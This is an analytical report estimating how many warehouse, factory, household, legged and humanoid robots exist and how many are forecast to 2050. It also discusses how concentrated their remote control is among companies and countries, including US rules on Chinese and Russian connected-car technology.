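Amazon has more than a million robots, most of them low platforms that carry shelves around its warehouses. Factories worldwide have about five million, nearly all of them fixed arms, and households probably have between 90 and 170 million, mainly vacuum cleaners. All three groups are far larger than the fleets of driverless vehicles and delivery drones, but most of these machines never leave one building or garden.

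### Amazon's warehouse fleet

Amazon delivered its millionth robot to a warehouse in Japan in mid-2025, which made it the world's largest operator of mobile robots, according to Quartz's *Amazon now has 1 million robots*. In October 2026, Scott Dresser, who runs Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica only that the fleet exceeded one million, 虎嗅 reported. A month later, Koetsier (2026), in *Amazon’s HR Leader On How Robots Will Work With Humans*, suggested "well over a million, maybe even 1.5 million", but gave no basis for the higher number.

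Earlier counts allow a better estimate. Amazon had more than 520,000 shelf-carrying robots ("drive units") in 2022, according to an analysis by the technology publication btw.media. If that figure dates from the middle of the year, the company added about 480,000 robots over the next three years, or 160,000 a year. At that pace, the total would have reached about 1.24 million in December 2026. If the total instead kept growing by about 24 percent a year, as it did over those three years, it would have reached 1.37 million. To reach Koetsier's 1.5 million, Amazon would have had to add about 30,000 robots a month since mid-2025, more than twice the earlier rate.

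A total of 1.2 to 1.4 million robots is therefore plausible, but the number in use could be closer to one million. Amazon describes an earlier total of 750,000 as the number it had produced and deployed since it bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012, and a cumulative total like this would include machines that have worn out.

Most of the robots carry shelves of goods to workstations, where a person or a robotic arm picks out the items. A Hercules drive unit, about 20 centimetres high, slides under the shelves and lifts up to 567 kilograms. A newer model, Titan, lifts up to 1,130 kilograms. Central software gives both models their overall direction, and they find their position from markers on the floor. They work in areas that only authorised specialists may enter. If one breaks down, staff may have to stop traffic in a much larger area before they can go in safely, according to a 2019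 MIT project described by btw.media.

Proteus is the main exception. It moves carts weighing up to about 400 kilograms to the loading dock, using sensors to avoid people and objects. The version Amazon announced in June 2026 takes instructions in plain language (Dent, *Amazon's New Proteus Warehouse Robot Is Fully Autonomous*, 2026), and Amazon plans to deploy it in Europe in 2027 (Tech Times, *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push*, 2026). The number of Proteus robots would be a good guide to how much of the fleet works among people, but none of these totals lists them separately.

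Amazon has only a few thousand arms that can pick up goods or parcels, but Dresser expected the number to more than double in 2026. More than 1,000 of them are Robin arms, which sort parcels, according to an older Amazon page.

Amazon can change the way much of this fleet moves by changing its shared software. In 2025 it introduced DeepFleet, an AI system that the technology site GeekWire compares to a traffic controller. Amazon says DeepFleet makes robot travel 10 percent more efficient. Amazon's cloud service also stores and processes data from the robots, but btw.media points out that the company has not published enough to show which functions depend on the cloud.

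Amazon has a million robots in just over 300 facilities, an average of roughly 3,000 at each. It employs about 1.2 million people in its warehouses, according to GeekWire's figures, or about one worker per robot. Those workers are nearly all the people its robots could physically reach.

### Professional service robots

Companies sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24 percent more than in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The IFR uses the term for robots that do paid work outside manufacturing, and its definitions exclude most drones and driverless cars. Transport and logistics robots accounted for 117,500 of the sales. Hospitality robots, which include guides and machines for remote video visits, came second, and cleaning robots third.

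These figures can hardly include Amazon's fleet, because the 160,000 robots it adds each year would alone exceed the IFR's total for all transport and logistics robots. Amazon makes its own machines, and the IFR may not classify many of them as robots, since it excludes vehicles that cannot choose their own path. Hercules is a borderline case because it makes some decisions about its movements.

The IFR's figures also cover only the 238 suppliers in its sample, with no adjustment for the rest of the industry. The sample changes every year, and the federation strongly discourages comparing editions. The growth rates it publishes within one edition are safer to use.

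The release gives sales but not the number of robots in use. If professional service robots last five years and sales grew by 10 percent a year before 2024, about 950,000 of the surveyed suppliers' robots were still in use at the end of 2025. Both assumptions are rough, and a hospital robot may last much longer than a restaurant robot.

Most transport and logistics robots are still sold outright, but renting is becoming more popular and is already dominant in the United States. A supplier that rents out a robot has good reason to keep a network link to it for maintenance and billing. One supplier may therefore operate machines in hundreds of unrelated buildings.

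### Factory robots

Factories had about five million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published in September 2026. The previous edition's figure for 2024 was 4,664,000. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 354,000 of them in China, compared with 542,000 worldwide in 2024. Subtracting the growth in the total from the number installed implies that only about 180,000 robots left the count in 2025.

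The IFR uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot, an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator" with at least three axes of movement. A fixed arm meets this definition, since it can switch from welding car bodies to stacking boxes with a change of program and tools. Leaving arms out would exclude most of the machines that industry calls robots.

Factory arms, however, add little to a count of machines that can reach people, because they can't travel. An arm typically reaches between one and three metres, and many work behind fences or light barriers. If all five million could reach three metres in every direction, they would cover about 140 square kilometres, roughly a third more than the city of Paris. Nearly all of that area is factory floor, where few people other than staff go.

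It is also unclear how many arms are remotely controllable. Many receive programs over a factory's internal network, and some makers offer remote monitoring, but the IFR's headline figures do not separate these from arms with no outside connection. An arm on a wheeled base can move between workstations, but usually only within one plant.

### Estimating the household fleet

Household robots are by far the largest group. The IFR counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, up 37 percent from an implied total of about 25.0 million in 2024. Most are robot vacuum cleaners, but the total also includes lawn mowers and other household and companion robots. Lawn mowers probably account for two to four million a year, though this is a rough judgement.

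Turning sales into an installed base requires three assumptions: sales before 2024 grew by 10 percent a year, sales in 2026 were the same as in 2025, and each robot lasts five years. The number in use at the end of 2026 is then the sum of sales from 2026 back to 2022, in millions:

*34.2 + 34.2 + 25.0 + 22.7 + 20.6 = 136.7*

The result depends mostly on how long a robot stays in use. Batteries and brushes are cheap to replace, but many owners buy a new robot instead, and others keep an old one but stop using it.

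| Assumed working life | In use, end of 2025 (millions) | In use, end of 2026 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 82 | 93 |
| 5 years | 121 | 137 |
| 7 years | 154 | 173 |

The assumption about earlier sales affects the total less. With a five-year life, the total for the end of 2026 would be about 143 million if sales had been flat before 2024, and 132 million if they had grown by 20 percent a year. If sales rose by another 37 percent in 2026, the total would be about 149 million. The true number could be even higher, because the IFR's sample does not include every supplier.

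Mowers probably make up only five to ten million of the total, since their sales were much smaller until recently. They have blades and work outdoors, but they stay within a boundary that the owner sets. A typical vacuum weighs a few kilograms, moves more slowly than a person walks, and cannot climb stairs.

There is no reliable count of household robots that depend on their maker's servers. The cheapest vacuums have only buttons or a handheld remote. Most others connect to the home's Wi-Fi, and their owners use an app that usually communicates with the robot through the maker's servers. Software updates normally come through those servers too. If half to nine-tenths of the household robots in use connect to their maker's servers, that is about 70 to 120 million robots.

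Most of these machines need the servers for remote control but not for cleaning. When the German company Vorwerk ended the cloud service for its Neato vacuums in late 2025, owners lost control through the app but could still start a cleaning run with the button on the robot.

### Four-legged robots

Four-legged robots are a much smaller group, but they can climb stairs and cross rough ground that stops most wheeled machines. The Chinese company Unitree is the largest maker, and its cheapest models cost a few thousand dollars or less. Other makers include China's Deep Robotics, Switzerland's ANYbotics and America's Boston Dynamics, which Hyundai controls. Boston Dynamics' Spot costs far more than Unitree's basic models and mainly inspects industrial sites.

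Manufacturers probably shipped 20,000 to 50,000 four-legged robots worldwide in 2025, and 50,000 to 120,000 may have been in use in late 2026. These are rough judgements, and the IFR does not list four-legged robots separately in its headline figures. Counts can also differ widely depending on whether they include small educational models and toys.

Researchers and hobbyists often steer these robots from nearby with a handheld controller. An inspection robot can follow a stored route around a plant, return to its dock to recharge, and take new instructions over the site's network. Only the inspection robots resemble a centrally controlled fleet, and they are probably a minority.

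### Projections to 2030

The best public forecast is for factory robot arms. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) expects annual installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. If installations grew steadily between those years, they would add about 2.9 million robots over the four years. The IFR assumes a robot works for 12 years, so about 1.2 million older ones would leave the count over the same period, and the installed base would be about 6.7 million at the end of 2029.

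The IFR's more than 3,000 member organisations include robot makers, which use its forecasts to plan production and investment and benefit if customers expect automation to spread. But the forecast is not extravagant, as it implies growth of about 7 percent a year after 2026, less than the 11 percent in 2025. The federation's reasons for expecting growth include labour shortages, ageing populations, and companies moving production back to high-wage countries.

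Most warehouse-robot forecasts come from market-research firms, which sell them to manufacturers and investors. The firms' free summaries often give only a market value in dollars. This is hard to convert into a number of machines because a simple shelf carrier and a complete robotic storage system have very different prices.

Recent sales give a rough alternative estimate. If the suppliers in the IFR's sample kept selling transport and logistics robots at their 2025 rate, they would deliver nearly 600,000 between 2026 and 2030. If sales instead kept growing by 21 percent a year, as they did in 2025, the total would be about 1.1 million, slightly less than Amazon's estimated fleet today.

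Amazon's fleet would reach about 1.9 million by the end of 2030 if it kept adding 160,000 robots a year, or 3.3 million if it kept growing by 24 percent a year. Both figures ignore retirements. The lower figure seems more likely, since each shelf carrier needs space in a suitable warehouse, and reaching the higher one would require adding nearly 650,000 robots in 2030 alone. The company is still expanding its production, with new sites in Texas and Indiana, according to InternetUA's *Amazon нарощує парк роботів і планує подвоїти кількість роботизованих рук* (2026).

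The household projection below uses a five-year working life for each robot. The low figure is based on sales staying at the 2025 level, and the high figure is based on sales growing 10 percent a year from 2025.

| Group | Latest estimate | Projection | Basis of projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | 5 million (end of 2025) | 6.7 million (end of 2029) | IFR installation forecast, 12-year life |
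| Amazon's robots | 1.2 to 1.4 million (December 2026) | 1.9 to 3.3 million (end of 2030) | Growth from 2022 to 2025, no retirements |
| Household robots | 93 to 173 million (end of 2026) | 171 to 230 million (end of 2030) | IFR sales for 2025, five-year life |

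## Humanoid robots

Makers had shipped roughly 65,000 humanoid robots worldwide by early December 2026, about as many as there are driverless delivery vans. Nearly all date from 2025 or 2026. A humanoid robot has a human-like upper body with two arms and moves on legs, though some counts include robots on wheels. In principle it can use the same doors, shelves and tools as a person, so some forecasters expect hundreds of millions of them by 2050. Most of today's humanoids perform for audiences, collect training data or serve research labs, and probably only a few thousand do paid work without a person's help.

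### Why the counts disagree

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, according to the Chinese technology site TechNode, while Counterpoint Research (2026) counted about 16,000 installed. The two firms nearly agree on the biggest makers. Omdia counted 5,168 robots from AgiBot of Shanghai and 4,200 from Unitree, and Counterpoint's market shares imply about 5,100 and 4,300. Almost the whole gap comes from smaller makers outside the top three, which account for about 2,600 robots in Omdia's total and about 5,800 in Counterpoint's.

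Counterpoint gives Tesla, one of those makers, nearly 5 percent of the 2025 total, or almost 800 Optimus robots. According to Omdia figures that Fortune (2026) quoted in June, Tesla and the American start-up Figure each shipped a few hundred at most. Tesla had not put Optimus on public sale, so its robots presumably stayed in its own buildings. A count of installations would include them, but a count of deliveries to customers might not. Morgan Stanley's forecasts for China, for example, cover only external sales and exclude prototypes, trials before an order and robots for internal use, according to a news item carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

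The counts for the first half of 2026 are further apart. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives an estimate of 19,100 from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. Counterpoint Research (2026) reported only that shipments exceeded 22,000, but its figures for one maker, Leju Robotics, allow a closer estimate. Leju shipped 650 robots and had 2.9 percent of the market:

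*650 ÷ 0.029 = about 22,400*

A third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). The highest figure, reported in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), is a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese makers alone had shipped more than 30,000.

| Who counted | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 |
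| Counterpoint | About 16,000 | About 22,400 |
| IDC | More than 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 |
| Chinese industry alliance (Chinese makers only) | – | More than 30,000 |

This time the firms' shipment counts for the leading makers differ too. Smart Analytics Global counts 8,400 robots for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree, while Counterpoint counts 9,700 and more than 7,000. AgiBot's own figure is a total of 20,000 humanoids built by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Counterpoint's figures for AgiBot from 2025 to September 2026 add up to about 19,400. Replacing its first-half figure with Smart Analytics Global's lowers the total to about 18,100. Counterpoint's count fits AgiBot's figure slightly better, although a maker always builds somewhat more robots than it has shipped.

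Wheeled robots probably explain little of the difference between Counterpoint's and IDC's figures, because both firms count them. Counterpoint includes AgiBot's wheeled G series and the wheeled robots of the Chinese maker Galbot, while IDC's total has a separate category for wheeled humanoids. Small, cheap models are a more likely cause. The Chinese company Noetix sells a humanoid called Bumi for less than $1,600, which one firm may count as a robot and another may exclude as a toy.

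Counterpoint also has the most recent figures, with more than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Adding the 16,000 from 2025 gives 54,000. If makers kept that pace in October and November, they shipped about 11,000 more, which brings the total to about 65,000. If each firm's later figures differ from Counterpoint's by the same proportion as in the first half, the total would be about 55,000 using the lower counts from Omdia and Smart Analytics Global, and about 73,000 using IDC's. All three totals leave out the few humanoids shipped before 2025 and include robots that have since broken down or gone into storage.

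### Who makes them

Two companies have made more than half of all humanoids since the start of 2025, but their lead shrank in the third quarter of 2026. The table shows each maker's share of the world total, based on Counterpoint's counts. The figures for the latest quarter come from Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). A dash means the maker was outside the top five.

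| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Nearly 32% | 43% | 28.8% |
| Unitree | 27% | 31% | 26.1% |
| UBTECH | Just over 5% | 4.4% | 19.8% |
| Galbot | – | 5% | 5% |
| Booster Robotics | – | – | 5.3% |
| Leju | 5% | 2.9% | – |
| Tesla | Nearly 5% | – | – |

UBTECH, a listed Shenzhen company, went from about 1,000 robots in six months to about 3,200 in three months. It had been known for its factory robots, but Infox.ru attributes the latest growth to a new series of lifelike robots that interact with visitors.

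The top five makers for 2026 are all Chinese. Smart Analytics Global estimates that Chinese companies accounted for more than 97 percent of first-half shipments, and Chinese customers for more than 85 percent of demand. IDC's figure for China is lower, at 77.9 percent. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) describes this as the share that China shipped, but it is more likely the share delivered within China, since IDC had put Chinese makers' share at 95 percent in 2025.

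Tesla could change this if it mass-produces Optimus. It is converting its Model S and Model X production lines in Fremont, California, for the robot. However, Elon Musk has delayed public sales until the end of 2027, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026).

### What the robots do

According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, data collection or research. About 19 percent went into guiding visitors or serving customers, 13 percent went to factories and 5 percent to warehouses. The mix has begun to shift since 2025, when shows, teaching, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85 percent, according to IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026).

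Smart Analytics Global classes more than 70 percent of first-half shipments as industrial or commercial, which can be reconciled with the breakdown above if "commercial" includes entertainment. AgiBot's X2, a half-size humanoid, is popular with Chinese firms that rent out robots for performances. Such rentals are a commercial use, but they are little evidence of whether the robot could do a warehouse worker's job.

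People closely control many of these robots. To collect data, a worker typically guides the robot's arms through a task, often from a remote-control rig, while the robot records the movements for training AI models. Robots on stage usually repeat preprogrammed routines. Fully autonomous navigation is not yet standard either, and only 38 percent of the teams used it at Beijing's half marathon for humanoids in April 2026.

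Research firms do not publish a count of humanoids that do paid work unaided, but Counterpoint's breakdown of first-half shipments gives an upper limit. About 37 percent, or roughly 8,300 machines, were service, factory and warehouse robots. Ethan Qi, an associate director at Counterpoint quoted by Infox.ru, described industrial and warehouse use in the third quarter as mostly experimental. Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026) found no commercial workforce deployment at scale as of May, and attributed demand to small projects, subsidies and partnerships.

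Some humanoid robots do real jobs, however. AgiBot's G2 checks screens, sound and radio emissions on a tablet production line in Nanchang, at the factory's normal pace. Galbot's project with Meituan has moved from trials to regular operation in pharmacies. The British supermarket chain ASDA has 100 of AgiBot's X2 robots guiding shoppers for more than ten hours a day. KEENON (2026), a Chinese maker of restaurant robots, says its humanoid prepared drinks and served customers without a remote operator, but this was at a trade show. A reasonable guess for the total number of humanoids doing real jobs in late 2026 is in the low thousands.

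Parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). More than 300 AgiBot robots began performing and giving tours at a Chimelong theme park in southern China on 24 September. Unlike Amazon's shelf carriers, these robots spend the day among the public. Chimelong's parks could have close to 1,000 of them by the end of the year.

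At least some makers can change their robots' abilities over a network. Leju's robots get new skills through Huawei's cloud service, and UBTECH's can learn skills from each other. Counterpoint expects dedicated platforms to manage and maintain rented humanoids.

### Shipments to 2030

Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship nearly 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030. The growth rate this requires is:

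*(500,000 ÷ 60,000)^(1/4) − 1 = 0.70, or 70 percent a year*

At that rate, annual shipments from 2026 to 2030 would be 60,000, 102,000, 173,000, 294,000 and 500,000, for a total of about 1.1 million robots. Retirements would reduce the number in use only a little, because most of the robots would be new. Even if every robot lasted just three years, about 970,000 would be in use at the end of 2030.

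The starting point is plausible. Counterpoint's count for 2026 would reach 60,000 if makers shipped 22,000 robots in the fourth quarter, about 37 percent more than in the third. If they only matched the third quarter's shipments, the total would be about 54,000, still more than three times the 2025 total. Growth of 70 percent a year would therefore be a marked slowdown.

Other forecasters expect more. IDC raised its forecast for 2030 shipments from 510,000 in April to more than 750,000 by October. Goldman Sachs raised its forecast from 256,000 to 890,000 in August, according to 龙玥's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone. It also raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Chen's *China's robot rush* (2026). The consultancy Roland Berger (2026) forecasts one million worldwide in 2030 in its baseline case and three million in its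 optimistic case.

The last column below gives the total for the five years, assuming steady growth. If a forecaster gives no figure for 2026, the calculation starts from 60,000.

| Forecaster | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2030 | Total, 2026 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | – | About 180,000 (inferred) | 0.6 million |
| Morgan Stanley, China only | 50,000 | 446,000 | 1.0 million |
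| Smart Analytics Global | 60,000 | 500,000 | 1.1 million |
| IDC | – | More than 750,000 | 1.5 million |
| Goldman Sachs | 75,000 | 890,000 | 1.8 million |
| Roland Berger, baseline | – | 1 million | 1.9 million |

Interact Analysis is the most sceptical. It forecasts just over 700,000 shipments in 2035, five years later than most of the others expect a similar number. Steady growth from 60,000 to that level would mean about 180,000 shipments in 2030, but the firm expects the market to take off only in 2032, so its figure for 2030 is probably lower. Goldman's figure for 2026 looks too high. To reach it, by Counterpoint's count, makers would have to ship 37,000 robots in the last three months of the year, more than twice as many as in the previous three.

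Forecasts generally put the total number of humanoids at one to two million by the end of 2030, though half a million would not be surprising.

Toyota's plan to deploy 400,000 factory robots from 2028, announced in September 2026, does not belong in this sum. Infox.ru describes all of them as humanoids, but The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026) explains that the number includes other robots and replacements for existing equipment, with 150,000 going to Toyota's plants and 250,000 to its suppliers'. Blake's *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* (2026) reports that Toyota has not disclosed how many will be humanoid.

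### Forecasts for 2035 to 2050

Forecasts for annual humanoid robot shipments in 2035 range from 700,000 to 30 million. Goldman Sachs expects 6.48 million, worth about $138 billion. In its latest report, summarised in 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026), the bank treats 2027 to 2029 as a testing period and expects mass adoption between 2030 and 2035. Omdia expects 2.6 million, according to Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026).

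Dividing each forecast's market value by its number of robots gives the average price it assumes.

| Forecaster | Shipments in 2035 | Market value | Implied price per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interact Analysis | More than 700,000 | $15 billion | About $21,000 |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.48 million | $138 billion | About $21,000 |
| Roland Berger, baseline | 10 million | $300 billion | $30,000 |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 30 million | $750 billion | $25,000 |

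Goldman and Interact Analysis imply almost the same price per robot, yet Goldman expects nine times as many robots, so cheaper hardware cannot explain the difference. Price also explains little of the change in Goldman's own forecast. In January 2024, Goldman Sachs (2024) forecast 1.4 million robots in 2035, citing a 40 percent fall in the cost of parts, which implied a price of about $27,000 per robot. Goldman's implied price has since fallen by roughly a fifth, while the number of robots it forecasts has more than quadrupled.

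The main disagreement is about how much human work each robot can replace. A delivery driver in Nantong costs about 5,500 yuan a month, or roughly $9,900 a year. A $21,000 robot that fully replaced a worker on that wage would pay for itself in just over two years, ignoring electricity, repairs and supervision. If it did half as much work, it would take more than four years, by which time it might be worn out. A robot that needed its own remote operator would save almost nothing.

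Goldman expects warehouses, led by Amazon and Walmart, to adopt humanoids first, followed by car plants, where final assembly and parts sorting still depend on people. It calculates that carmakers could widen their gross margins by 1 to 6 percent with robots costing $20,000 to $60,000, at adoption rates of 10 to 50 percent. About 40 percent of the executives it surveyed expected general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of their workflows within three to five years, though executives do not always follow such expectations with orders. Warehouses also have cheaper options, such as Amazon's low shelf carriers, which already eliminate much of the walking a humanoid would do.

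According to *Barclays Forecasts $200B Humanoid Robot Market by 2035, China Leads Deployments*, Barclays expects a market of up to $200 billion in 2035, based partly on demographics, and suggests that robots could fill 60 percent of the gap that ageing will leave in China's workforce. At Goldman's implied price per robot, $200 billion would buy about 9.4 million robots.

Goldman's figures imply that makers would ship about 17 million humanoids from 2031 to 2035, assuming steady growth, while Interact Analysis' figures imply about 2 million.

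Roland Berger forecasts annual shipments of 30 million humanoid robots in 2040 in its baseline case and 60 million in its optimistic case. For 2050, it forecasts 100 million and 200 million, at an implied price of $20,000 per robot. Even the 2050 baseline would exceed today's annual worldwide sales of new cars. According to RedUSERS's *Mil millones de robots humanoides para 2050* (2026), Morgan Stanley expects one billion humanoids by 2050, which presumably means robots in use. The two forecasts are roughly compatible, since Roland Berger's cases imply about 660 million and 1.3 billion robots in use at the end of 2050 if robots last ten years. RBC Capital Markets puts the potential market in 2050 at $9 trillion, more than twice the market value implied by Roland Berger's optimistic case.

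### Hands, reliability and batteries

Sceptics mostly doubt that the robots will be useful enough to justify these numbers. Smart Analytics Global, which itself forecasts rapid growth, lists manipulation accuracy, reliability, safety, cost and a shortage of training data among the remaining problems. IDC considers better hands critical for fine work. Toyota's humanoid ELEY needed about 1,500 practice runs over two weeks to fold T-shirts almost perfectly. That is quick for factory automation, but a general-purpose robot would have to learn hundreds of such tasks, or learn to apply skills from one task to another.

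Reliability matters because small error rates add up. A robot that handles 300 items an hour and succeeds 99 percent of the time makes three mistakes an hour. If a person has to fix each one, that limits how many robots one worker can look after. Factories can tolerate these mistakes less than theme parks can, which may be one reason robot use has grown faster in parks and shops.

Many current humanoids run for only a few hours on a charge, so ASDA's staff presumably recharge the robots or change their batteries during a ten-hour day. IDC considers batteries that can be swapped without switching the robot off an important advance. Without them, a company might need two robots to cover one job, which would increase the number of humanoids sold but make each job more expensive to automate.

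Humanoid robots are likely to take longer to spread in homes than in factories. Smart Analytics Global does not expect general-purpose household humanoids to reach a meaningful mass market within five years. Trade rules could also slow sales in the United States, where new foreign-made advanced robot models generally cannot get the radio approval they need for import or sale. Previously approved models can still be sold, and the government can grant conditional exceptions.

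## How the fleets compare, and who controls them

No fleet is at once large, driverless and free to travel. Connected cars are the largest group by far, but almost all need a driver. Fewer than 100,000 road vehicles worldwide can drive with nobody in charge.

The table lists the fleets roughly from largest to smallest. The remote-control column uses a scale of 1 (only reports data), 2 (accepts updates), 3 (accepts commands) and 4 (moves with no person in charge). Some counts are of shipments and others of machines in use, so small differences between rows mean little.

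| Fleet | Latest count | Yearly growth | Remote control | Able to move with no person in charge | Most under one operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected cars | 338.0 million (end of 2025) | 18% | 1 to 3 | Almost none | More than 22 million, BMW (2024) |
| Household robots | 93 to 173 million (end of 2026) | 12 to 13% (estimate) | 4 if online | Nearly all, within one home or garden | Unknown |
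| Factory robots | 5 million (end of 2025) | 9% | Unclear | Almost none, as nearly all are fixed | Unknown |
| Hobby, farm and business drones | Several million (mid-2020s) | Unknown | Mostly 2 | Few, mainly those with docks | Unknown |
| Amazon's robots | 1.2 to 1.4 million (December 2026) | 15 to 24% (estimate) | 4 | Nearly all, within warehouses | The whole fleet |
| Professional service robots | About 950,000 (end of 2025) | 24% (sales) | Mostly 3 or 4 | Many, usually within one site | Unknown |
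| Four-legged robots | 50,000 to 120,000 (late 2026) | Unknown | 2 to 4 | A minority | Unknown |
| Delivery vans | 60,000 to 75,000 (autumn 2026) | Nearly 100% | 4 | Nearly all | More than 40,000, Zelos (including other machines) |
| Humanoid robots | About 65,000 shipped (December 2026) | About 300% | 2 to 4 | A minority | About 20,000 built, AgiBot |
| Robotaxis | About 14,000 (December 2026) | 46% (Waymo only) | 4 | Most | 4,488, Waymo |
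| Mining trucks | Several thousand (mid-2020s) | Unknown | 4 | Nearly all, on closed sites | Unknown |
| Pavement robots | Several thousand (late 2025) | Unknown | 4 | Most | More than 2,700, Starship |
| Delivery drones | 800 to 4,000 (late 2026) | About 130% (Zipline's deliveries) | 4 | Nearly all | 340 to 1,150, Zipline (estimate) |
| Driverless lorries | Hundreds at most (late 2026) | Unknown | 4 | All | Unknown |

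On public roads, the largest fleet, connected cars, is the least able to act on its own. Robotaxis and delivery vans together number about 74,000 to 89,000, or roughly one for every 4,000 connected cars. This pattern doesn't hold indoors. Household robots are the second-largest fleet, and nearly all of them move around unattended, as do more than a million Amazon robots. But a robot vacuum weighs only a few kilograms, and a robot that carries shelves can't leave its warehouse, so a machine's weight and freedom to travel matter as much as its autonomy.

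The smaller fleets are mostly growing faster, but from a very low base. The connected car fleet grew by only 18 percent in 2025, but that added 51 million cars, more than 600 times the total number of driverless delivery vans. Tesla could abruptly add millions of driverless cars by updating the software in its customers' cars.

### The largest fleet under one operator

A company's faulty update or bad decision directly affects only the machines it controls. The largest fleet under one operator is therefore a better guide than the world total to how many machines a single mistake could affect. For example, when Waymo stopped freeway trips in November 2026, the decision applied to its 4,488 cars but not to the roughly 9,500 other robotaxis.

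The small fleets are the most concentrated. Waymo and Pony.ai have about half of the world's robotaxis, and Neolix and Zelos have at least four-fifths of the delivery vans. BMW's 22 million cars were less than a tenth of all connected cars in 2024, but they outnumbered today's robotaxis and delivery vans by more than 200 to one. Carmakers that sell more cars than BMW, such as Toyota and Volkswagen, may well have larger connected fleets.

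The lack of a figure for household robots is a serious gap. Probably 70 to 120 million of these robots connect to their makers' servers, and a company with a fifth of them would operate 14 to 24 million, about as many machines as BMW.

### Suppliers that several fleets share

One supplier's software can run machines sold under several brands. The clearest documented example is Zelos, whose driving system also runs more than 10,000 machines from other manufacturers. A fault in one software upgrade could therefore affect several brands at once, a risk that counting fleets by brand would miss.

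Shared chips are harder to trace. In October 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before companies can sell them in the United States, barred two products because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of China's Huawei. According to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026), there is no central list of the companies whose parts trigger this ban, so manufacturers have to check for themselves. However, a chip supplier usually can't send commands to the finished machine, so sharing its chips spreads the effects of a design fault more than it spreads control.

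A drone's brand name can also hide its real supplier. Moon (2026), in *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands*, reported on action against several companies suspected of doing this. If the suspicions are right, more American drones depend on DJI than sales under its own brand suggest.

### Concentration by country

The largest known operators of robotaxis, delivery vans, delivery drones, warehouse robots and humanoids are all Chinese or American. Chinese companies have about half of the robotaxis and nearly all the delivery vans, and make most humanoids and consumer drones. Miller (2026) told a US government commission in *Taking a Bigger Byte* that China has also become the world's largest car producer. American companies lead in warehouse robots and probably in delivery drones.

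Concentration by country matters because one government may be able to give orders to many operators. This risk is central to the US case against Chinese and Russian car technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) argues that both countries can legally compel carmakers and their suppliers to cooperate with intelligence services.

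Where a machine was built is a poor guide to who controls it. Waymo's software, for example, drives the Ojai vans that Zeekr builds in China.

### US rules on Chinese and Russian cars

The Commerce Department's rule, which took effect in March 2025, bans hardware and software that connect a car to the outside world, as well as automated-driving software, if they come from companies with close ties to China or Russia. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. Carmakers with close ties to either country also can't sell new cars with such systems from model year 2027, even if they build the cars in the United States. The rule doesn't cover vehicles over 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

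The department's two main concerns are that foreign governments could collect sensitive data and manipulate cars remotely. It set no fleet size at which these risks become unacceptable, though its 2024 proposal would have automatically exempted companies making fewer than 1,000 connected vehicles to relieve small businesses.

Officials did cite numbers when they promoted the rule. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the worst theoretical outcome as "a couple million cars on the road and the software were disabled", according to Asia Financial. In PYMNTS's *US Moves to Secure Connected Car Economy by Banning Foreign Technologies*, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that cars last 10 to 15 years. At that lifespan, a company with moderate sales of 200,000 cars a year would build up a fleet of two to three million.

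SecurityWeek noted that cars in the United States used little Chinese or Russian software when the department proposed the ban in 2024. The Council on Foreign Relations welcomed the attempt to act before the threat grew too large to address, but still saw gaps in how the government protects data.

Dingell (2024), in *Letter to Commerce on Connected Vehicle Technology NPRM*, wrote that nearly 70 percent of vehicles on American roads were connected. That would be about 200 million of the country's roughly 290 million vehicles, or more than 80 percent of Berg Insight's world total at the end of 2023. The letter presumably used a much broader definition than Berg Insight did.

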